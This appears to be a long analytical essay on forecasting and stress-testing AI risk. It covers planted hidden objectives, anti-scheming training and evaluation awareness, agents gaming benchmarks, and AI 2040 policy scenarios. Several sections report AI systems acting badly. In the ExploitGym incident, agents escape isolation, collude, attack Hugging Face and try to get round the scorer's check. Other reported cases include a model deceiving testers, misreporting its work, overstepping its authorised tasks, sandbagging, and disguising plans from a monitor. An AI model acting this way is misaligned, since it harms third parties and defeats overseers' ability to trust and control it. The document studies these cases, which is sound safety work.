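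The two positions fit together if the pessimist keeps counting the probability of the better world. Call it *q*, and suppose that survival has a 50% chance there and a 1% chance everywhere else. Working on the better world is worth more only when

0.25*q* > 0.0099(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.038.

He can therefore aim at a world with a probability of 20%, or even 5%, but not at the 0.8% future from the earlier example, in which a researcher assumed away three obstacles. Amber's mistake is leaving out *q*.

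Nobody has measured this curve, and the same effort may not produce the same progress in every world. If everyone else is already working on the even-chance world, the next person may do more good elsewhere.

### What a stress-tester still has to forecast

Even a rare flaw can matter if something will search for it. Otherwise, its importance depends on how common it is. The company therefore has to estimate how likely its system is to be hostile and how well the system can search. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the system wants to do harm, and that one plan in a thousand is harmful and gets past the reviewers. If a hostile system could examine 10,000 plans, the overall chance that it finds a harmful one is about 10%. If it could examine only 100, the chance is about 1%. The company gains more from better reviewing when the system's search is weaker.

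Shlegeris and Yudkowsky agree about adversarial selection but make different forecasts about capability. Yudkowsky gives more weight to a scenario in which a system becomes superintelligent during training and escapes an isolated computer by exploiting unknown physics. Shlegeris thinks a hostile system would probably wait until its developers connected it to the internet, which they will want to do early because that is how they make money. A company has to worry about every training run if it believes Yudkowsky, but can concentrate more on what happens before and after release if it believes Shlegeris.

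Security experts have to make the same kind of judgement. Schneier on Security's *Mickens on Security* quotes a joke by James Mickens that your adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. If it is not Mossad, a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough. Someone who prepares for Mossad when the threat is a petty thief will waste a lot of effort.

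The size of the possible loss also matters. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked in fraud prevention asked whether companies with lax security were making a mistake. The reader said that companies lose money to fraud every year and would go out of business if the losses were 100 times larger, but that this seemed unlikely. Another reader answered that many small holes would leave him unsure how large the losses could become. Coral accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is reasonable for software that handles no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone. Her argument about Topaz therefore depends on a forecast that a failure would be serious. The case for extreme caution with AI depends on a similar forecast, that developers might not be able to recover from a failure.

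Some critics won't accept such forecasts without a demonstration. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* argues that people who worry about a danger before anyone has an example of it are almost certainly giving one hypothesis too much attention. It endorses the rule that people should get credit for finding a security failure only after demonstrating it, ideally in a deployed product or at least in a toy program. The rule is a sensible way to reward people for finding flaws, but a poor way to decide on precautions when the first demonstration could be a disaster. Researchers can sometimes get a demonstration without waiting for a disaster by provoking the failure in a trained model under controlled conditions, but they then have to estimate how often it would happen outside the experiment.

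## Stress tests of trained models, 2025–2026

Researchers who stress-test a trained model have to make the failure happen, which proves it is possible. Christiano, by contrast, could reject a safety method because of a hypothetical failure in a network that nobody had built. If a stress test finds no failure, the testers may not have been skilled enough to find one, or the model may behave differently during a test.

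### A goal planted for auditors to find

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) by training a model to pursue a goal its users wouldn't want, then asking other teams to discover the goal.

The goal was a form of reward hacking. Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second model that has learned from human ratings how to score answers. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases and to keep quiet about doing so. The language model also exploited biases left out of this second step, which suggests it had learned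 something more general than how to exploit particular biases.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves) and training data, and all three found the goal, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the goal.

This suggests that auditors need more access than an ordinary customer has, but there were only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the extra access. The teams also knew that there was something to find, and the training data included documents describing the biases. There might be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident.

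The design is still useful because the experimenters know the right answer and can score the auditors. Suppose a company's auditors find 75% of planted faults and never report a fault that isn't there. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, a clean audit should lower this to

(0.2 × 0.25)/(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%.

Without the planted faults, the company would have had to guess the 75%. It still has to assume that accidental faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

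### Covert actions before and after training

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). In this research, "scheming" means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Because scheming is hard to measure directly, the study counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

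In deliberative alignment, developers train a model to reason about written principles before it acts. Researchers used this method to train OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini on principles that prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training scenarios. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

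The study also reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers looked for it in the reasoning that models write out before answering. By altering that reasoning, they found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test than when they didn't.

This makes the low rates harder to interpret, because a model that has stopped acting covertly and one that stops only when it recognises a test would produce the same results. The honest and dishonest reporters in the diamond vault example likewise gave the same answers whenever people could check. The training may therefore have both changed the model's behaviour and made the test worse at measuring it.

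If the 0.4% and the 20.6% describe the same runs, the test awareness that the model wrote down can explain very little of the improvement. Even if the model never acted covertly when its reasoning mentioned a test, its covert rate in the other 79.4% of runs would be 0.4/0.794, or about 0.5%, which is still far below 13%.

If test awareness alone explained the drop in covert actions, the model would still act covertly in 13% of the runs where it didn't recognise the test, as before. It would also have to recognise the test in about 97% of runs and mention this in only about a fifth of them. That seems a lot to assume, so the training probably did reduce covert actions. But models can use information without mentioning it, so nobody can tell from the model's written reasoning how often it actually recognised the test.

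### What 300 clean runs can show

Even a model that can't recognise a test may pass one by luck. Suppose the company with the human raters runs its new system 300 times on tasks meant to provoke a certain failure, and the failure never occurs. If the system really failed in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

A higher failure rate would make the clean result even less likely. This is what the company means if it says with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately this limit.

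A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but 300 runs can't show that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million runs without a failure.

The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. If the company wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times, and the result depended entirely on the scenario, it would have only 30 independent results. The upper limit would then be about 9.5% instead of 1%.

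Finally, the limit holds only if the system is used in conditions that resemble the test. If the system recognises half of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only 150 runs provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the limit rises to about 2%. If it recognises every run, the company has learned nothing about how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. The limit also doesn't apply when someone deliberately looks for inputs that cause a failure.

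### Training against ten known failures

Once researchers have a test for a failure, others can train models to avoid it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could find such training methods by themselves. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief).

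For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent described a proposed method in writing before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but weren't allowed to use their questions, and they couldn't make the small model copy a stronger one. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

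They measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed, so raising a score from 60% to 80% would close half of the gap. They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve the score on every benchmark.

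For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. But when the agents improved scores on only one benchmark, the gains didn't extend to other tests. Training a model against a single stress test may therefore do little to improve its behaviour outside that test.

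The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, random variation with a standard deviation of two points would make the top score about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

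Some agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, agents made training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, though, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

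Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to what AI companies might use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it was optimizing for this audit. They rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness, a sensible precaution after the covert-action study, but could do so only when they detected the increase.

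All of this depends on a good measure of the failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that some important tasks in alignment research are hard to check, so people and AI agents could overlook the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the next system is safe. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using benchmarks to judge whether a method works. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to research without such measures, and that agents can't improve a score for a failure nobody has noticed.

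### What researchers can learn from chimpanzees

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, criticised much of the evidence for scheming. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after he published.

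Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research repeats several of these mistakes. They say it often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated terms. They stress that not every study has all these faults and that future systems may well scheme.

The best-known example that Summerfield and colleagues discuss is a report that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of chess programs, o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just have been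 bad moves.

The criticism about controls is the most useful one for designing stress tests. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This shows that models can hide what they know, but a model that follows instructions would be expected to do the same. Similarly, a model told to finish a task "at all costs" and also to shut itself down has conflicting orders. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict on a harmless subject, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers just as much there, its wavering over shutdown is little evidence of a desire to survive.

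Summerfield and colleagues also object to some claims about evaluation awareness. In an earlier study, models could often distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues say this doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself. The covert-action study, published two months later, answers part of this objection because it examined models' reasoning during the tests and checked whether changing that reasoning affected behaviour. For a company deciding whether to trust its test results, the change in behaviour matters more than whether the model can be said to "know" it is being tested.

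Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that anecdotes are enough when people care about the worst case. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and that you have to see whether it happens again to tell which. That is fair, but a single reproducible failure still refutes a claim that a model never deceives anyone.

The paper also anticipates the objection that the danger is so great that people should accept weaker evidence. It replies that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone assesses the evidence. This is right, but the stakes can affect what people do with the evidence. A company that honestly estimates a 5% chance of a serious failure can still delay a release because the loss would be enormous.

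They concede more to the objection that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do. Adding every possible control could delay a study until its models are out of date, so they accept that researchers sometimes need to publish early. But in 2025, they thought the field favoured speed over rigour too heavily.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model's ability to scheme creates a risk even if the model doesn't tend to scheme. But they consider this a different order of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. A year later, some of OpenAI's agents went well beyond their instructions.

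### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Because of a mistake in the benchmark, many had impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.

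They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept. But they expected it to check how they had got those answers, so they spent days looking for a way around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put one in place. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

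OpenAI's testing had relied on the agents being isolated from outside systems and from each other. Isolation from outside systems failed, and a test meant to safely measure a dangerous ability harmed another company. The agents' isolation from each other also failed, so their runs were no longer independent, which undermines any calculation that depends on independence, like the one about 300 clean runs.

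An invented example shows how much communication can matter. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a harmful trick. If the agents are isolated, there is a 70% chance that at least one discovers it, but on average only about one agent will have it. If they can communicate, one agent's discovery may spread to all 1,200. Someone who tested the agents separately would conclude that the trick was very rare. METR also found that groups did things that a single agent probably couldn't have done, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

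The investigators reported counts as well as striking quotations, as Summerfield and colleagues had recommended. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. This doesn't mean that 90% of such agents would attack a company on their own. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so only a few per cent of them took part, although most of the others may never have come across the group. There was also no control group of agents with solvable tasks.

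METR's evidence has other limits. OpenAI chose which period METR investigated, and the investigators couldn't run the main model involved. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small falsified sections, and they couldn't rule out others they had missed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

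One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation than hostile aims: the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer helped them do so. This fits METR's account fairly well and is the kind of modest explanation that Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to consider. It is not very comforting, because companies train agents to try hard, and Hugging Face suffered the attack whatever the agents' aims were.

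The incident counters one of the main criticisms of scheming research, because nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking a company. The impossible tasks did put the agents under pressure, but the tasks were impossible by accident, and people also give AI agents impossible tasks in ordinary work.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, and some larger runs for longer. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company should not rely on isolated environments alone to contain very capable models.

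### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but cancelled the release because of internal test results. On 28 September it said that the model had not met its safety standards. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

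Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there had been a trade-off between this persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. The Hugging Face agents had shown how much harm a persistent agent can do when it can't complete its task properly.

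OpenAI could see without a forecast that this model fell short of its standard. But the reports by Rai and Mint describe the failures and not how often they happened, so readers can't tell how far short it fell. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, also had problems. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

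Eight days earlier, a different model that was still in training got limited internet access although it was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and tool use for its most capable models and used AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems.

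ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that these agents found several ways to escape and to communicate with each other, and that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. That claim is narrow and covers only OpenAI's own search. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research also searched OpenAI's internal system and found several new vulnerabilities.

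OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

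Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, so it is worrying that GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6 in a related respect. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't check because the published comparison is with GPT-6.

The rise in evaluation awareness also makes the similar test scores less reassuring. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of test runs, and neither fails when it recognises a test. If the older model recognises 20% of the tests, it fails in 1.25% of the remaining runs. If the newer one recognises 60%, it fails in 2.5% of the remaining runs, twice the older model's rate, even though their overall scores are the same. Testers therefore need to measure awareness along with failures to compare one model with the next. Zvi says it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise evaluations unless OpenAI changes course,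 but more signs of awareness don't establish that.

OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such arguments are closer to the strictest standard on the scale that Christiano's reader proposed. A safety case that relies on test results also relies on the premise that the model behaves much the same when it doesn't recognise a test. Anyone making that argument for GPT-6.2 Astra would have to explain why the model's greater evaluation awareness doesn't undermine this premise.

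## Scenario scrutiny and AI 2040, a scenario written to test a plan

OpenAI could run GPT-6.1 Astra many times before deciding whether to release it. Governments can't try out an AI treaty or law this way, so anyone who wants to find its faults beforehand has to look for them on paper. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, describes a way to do this.

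The supporter of a proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which people adopt it and it makes the world better. At each step she asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. If a company in her story could gain by breaking a rule and doesn't, she has to explain why or change the story. She then varies her assumptions, for example by supposing that alignment is much harder than she expects, that the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or that AI develops slowly enough for China to build its own chip industry.

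A plan fails scenario scrutiny if its supporter can't find one plausible story in which it succeeds. This test is much easier to pass than Christiano's, which rules out a safety method if he can find one plausible story in which it fails. The authors still think many AI policy proposals would fail scenario scrutiny.

### Faults that a story can expose

Some proposals turn out to have little content. Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may discover, when she has to write down who builds what and who decides, that she supports democracy but has no actual plan. The authors call such phrases "applause lights".

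Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. Proposals for government retraining, for example, assume that workers will find new jobs as they did after earlier waves of automation. If AI takes over all office work in a scenario, the writer has to say how many manual jobs are left, how many jobs customers would still prefer a person to do, and how long automated researchers would take to build robots that can do the manual work as well. The retraining scheme in the British Transformation Economy scenario faced much the same problem.

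A plan can also stop too early. Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI, but the writer Gwern, whom the authors quote, asks what America would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese projects, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. A plan to win the race can leave this choice open, but a scenario has to continue after the race is over.

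The authors also found a fault in their own draft. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. Each country would need to check that the other was complying, but much of the technology for this did not exist. They therefore added an earlier crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". They say this also changed their present-day policy priorities. A list of recommendations could have included both the agreement and the research without revealing the problem with their timing. Putting dates on events is a good way to find such mistakes.

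Their last example is legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. They add such a law to AI 2027 at the point where OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with its Chinese rival two months behind. OpenBrain could lose control of the system if it continues, but would lose its lead if it stops. The law may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it is hard to see how it would help here, because a company that fears losing the race will not worry much about a lawsuit, and nobody can sue after an AI takeover.

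A supporter of liability could answer that she worries mainly about criminals misusing AI, and that the threat of damages would make companies more careful because the courts would still exist afterwards. She could also answer that liability is only one useful measure among several. The authors accept both answers. They criticize people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still recommend liability, and they say the method is most useful for "grand plans".

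One reader objected to the question about equilibrium because political leaders often don't follow their country's interests. If Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump on television, the reader wrote, the two countries' incentives would hardly change, but American policy would. The authors had partly anticipated this in a footnote saying that actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but that the writer should explain why. This exception makes the rule more realistic but also easier to get around, since a writer can usually think of a reason for someone to behave as the plan requires.

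### How far to bend the mainline

The AI Futures Project suggests a different test for a modest policy. A supporter of the policy takes the future she expects by default, adds the policy, and sees what changes. Often the outcome will be the same, which is acceptable for a small improvement. She then looks for a scenario in which the policy does matter, and asks how likely it is and how far she had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" to get there.

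Take the liability law again, with invented numbers. Suppose it matters only if the main danger is misuse (40%), the courts and the company survive the harm (50%, given the first condition), and the expected damages are large enough to change the company's plans (30%, given the other two). The probability of all three is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

If the law cuts the risk of a disaster in that world from 20% to 10%, it reduces the overall risk by 0.6 percentage points. That reduction could easily justify a cheap law, but supporters shouldn't present the law as the answer to the dangers of AI.

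The result depends on how the supporter describes the world in which her policy helps. Any fully detailed story is improbable, so even an excellent policy will look useless if she uses the probability of one such story. She should instead estimate the probability of the loosest conditions under which the policy makes a difference. A critic can then ask whether she has left out a condition.

### Costs, and what a plausible success proves

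The authors list four drawbacks. A story follows one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which parts the authors are confident about, which are guesses, or which details the plan depends on. The authors try to address this with footnotes and supplements. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles, so they recommend giving busy officials the list too.

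Writers may become more confident in their plan while still being confused about parts they glossed over. The authors reply that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find some of what remains. They think the biggest risk is that people attach too much weight to one scenario, which the simulation heuristic makes more likely. They recommend choosing policies that would also work in many other futures, and writing several scenarios with different starting points. This advice is sound but time-consuming to follow, since their next big scenario took most of their time for a year. However, they say even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

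Scenario planning starts from several possible futures, whereas scenario scrutiny starts from a single plan and tries to strengthen it. Its proponents compare it to asking a general which army will take which beach, by what date, and how it will respond to the counterattack, instead of accepting a plan to land everyone and head for the capital.

They also say that passing the test isn't enough. A builder bidding for a contract has to submit a blueprint and cost estimates, but the client doesn't have to hire every builder who does. Suppose that, out of 100 plausible futures, a plan prevents a disaster in 10, causes one in 20 and makes no difference in the other 70. A supporter can write a believable success story set in one of the 10. To find out that the plan causes more disasters than it prevents, someone has to look at the other 90 as well and estimate how common each kind of future is.

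A plan with one success story meets the lowest standard on the scale that Christiano's reader proposed, although the story is harder to write when every actor must follow its incentives. The "what if?" questions can move a plan towards the second standard, which requires a serious search for failures. Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. If people who know the subject well can't describe any believable future in which a grand plan works, they probably shouldn't adopt it.

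### Five ways to respond to China

The group used the method at full scale in *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026. Its named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described how the story begins. Without a change of policy, AI companies would build superintelligence in 2030, which was Larsen's median date. Kokotajlo expected it sooner. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which helps a little but doesn't stop the race. By 2028, the companies may be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its military, and AI dominates the presidential election. The unnamed winner carries out the policy he or she argued for.

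The candidates have five policies to choose from, which the authors arrange roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible, which is the default |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety, while staying ahead of China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes |
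| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly, with each side checking the other |
| S | Makes a deal to shut down advanced AI development |

Kokotajlo admitted to Lawfare that there are other options. For example, the United States could slow down by itself and hope that China does the same.

AI 2040 recommends Plan A, but its authors don't expect it to happen. They give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo recorded in late July (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. He also thought that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his odds of Plan D from 30% to 20%, according to revised figures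 the Lawfare host read out in early August.

### How the agreement works

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the agreement step by step. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of these chips. Both countries move the chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other country can see what the chips are doing.

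In AI 2040, some data centres only serve customers, whose conversations stay private. Companies train new models in other data centres, and have to publish everything they do there except the models' weights. AI 2040 calls this total research transparency. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it would let outside scientists spot dangerous training methods, and help companies in other countries catch up so that no single company or government controls the best AI.

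In the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. For several years, huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside secure data centres, where people and other AI systems watch them for signs of sabotage. By 2040, the governments trust AI enough to give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and soon afterwards it builds superintelligence.

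This is slow only compared with the alternative. According to Rodriguez and Cox, just 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year. A "citizens' dividend" replaces lost wages.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Agreements break down, and he points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous system on hardware that is easy to hide. And China or the United States might have hidden some chips from the start.

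A reader of the announcement on LessWrong didn't understand why a secret Chinese project would need more than ten years to finish what an open race would finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that the project would have too few chips. In the story, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The secret project therefore has about 1/200 of the computing power that everyone else uses for AI research.

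Kokotajlo's guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes research about three times slower. By this rule, a 200-fold cut would make it about 12 times slower:

3^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

A year of work would then take the project about 12 years, close to the authors' estimate of more than a decade. But if a tenfold cut made research only twice as slow, the same calculation would give about five years, and the project could finish well before 2040. The plan depends a good deal on how much such a cut slows research, which nobody has measured well.

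How much research depends on computing power also determines how dangerous it would be if the agreement collapsed. By then the world might have 100 times as many chips, and Kokotajlo guesses that a new race would go about ten times as fast. AI 2040 therefore proposes that the new data centres have kill switches that either country can use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them in a war, though the owners would presumably destroy the chips first. If research depends less on computing power than Kokotajlo thinks, the kill switches matter less but the secret project matters more.

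Kill switches can't destroy published research. One reader worried that if the agreement failed, dozens of companies around the world would know how to build what only a few could have built before. As a partial answer, the authors propose discouraging new algorithms and letting AI improve mostly through more computing power, so that there is less new knowledge to spread.

### An America that always chooses well

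Not every actor in the scenario follows its incentives, which breaks one of the method's rules. Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably and try to thwart America when it suits them.

AI 2040 has to assume that the US government follows its advice, because it describes what would happen if the government did. But it assumes much more than one good decision in 2029. Later presidents have to keep the agreement through at least two more elections, resist starting a secret project of their own, and pay the dividend. Alexander says the scenario relies on trustworthy AI advisers to make voters and politicians more sensible. That may happen, but it is the kind of optimistic assumption the scenario's method is meant to question.

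Others thought even the first decision was implausible. Semafor wrote that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. It also asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity might be a better sales pitch. He said the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and he hoped people with more political skill would make the plan more appealing. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he defended recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

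This is a fair answer for someone who wants to know which policy is best, but campaigners also have to consider what they can achieve. Suppose a campaign could give an ambitious plan a 10% chance of adoption, and the plan would cut the risk of catastrophe by 35 percentage points. The campaign would then reduce the risk by 3.5 points in expectation. If another campaign could give a weaker plan a 50% chance of adoption, and that plan would cut the risk by 10 points, the expected reduction would be 5 points.

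The most important political criticism came in a long comment below the announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog. The commenter doubted that American politicians would come to see AI and China as one problem by 2028, as the story requires. They also noticed that none of the plans has the US government simply take over the AI companies. They thought this could happen because voters dislike these companies, the candidates in the story are already competing to propose dramatic measures, and the country once went as far as banning alcohol. They also thought the Defense Production Act gave the government the legal authority. Finally, they doubted that a government that really believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

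Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if all the leading companies are in one country, its government could nationalise them and put one man in control of all the best AI. Plan A is meant to prevent this by helping companies elsewhere to catch up. This explains why he wouldn't recommend a takeover, but not why a president wouldn't order one in 2029, before companies elsewhere have caught up. Asking the question about equilibrium should bring up exactly this case, in which a president has both the power and a strong political reason to act. The scenario could have included a branch for it, as it does for a secret Chinese project.

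AI 2040 models China's leaders more strictly, though perhaps not strictly enough. A LessWrong reader complained that the scenario explains why the deal would be good for China, but not for Xi and his inner circle, who would lose power relative to their own citizens. Someone replied that Xi and his circle would be in greater danger if the United States won the race, but conceded that Chinese leaders don't yet seem to see AI that way.

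The scenario concludes that a secret project wouldn't be worth trying for China because it would have less than a 10% chance of victory. Another reader, on the AI Futures Project's blog, objected that China might benefit just from slowing America down. The conclusion also depends on what China stands to lose. Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of giving China control of the most powerful AI, and otherwise gets caught and ends the agreement. If China assigns zero value to a return to the race, cheating is worthwhile whenever it values victory more than ten times as highly as the agreement, as some governments might.

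### Shutting down, and a story about fish

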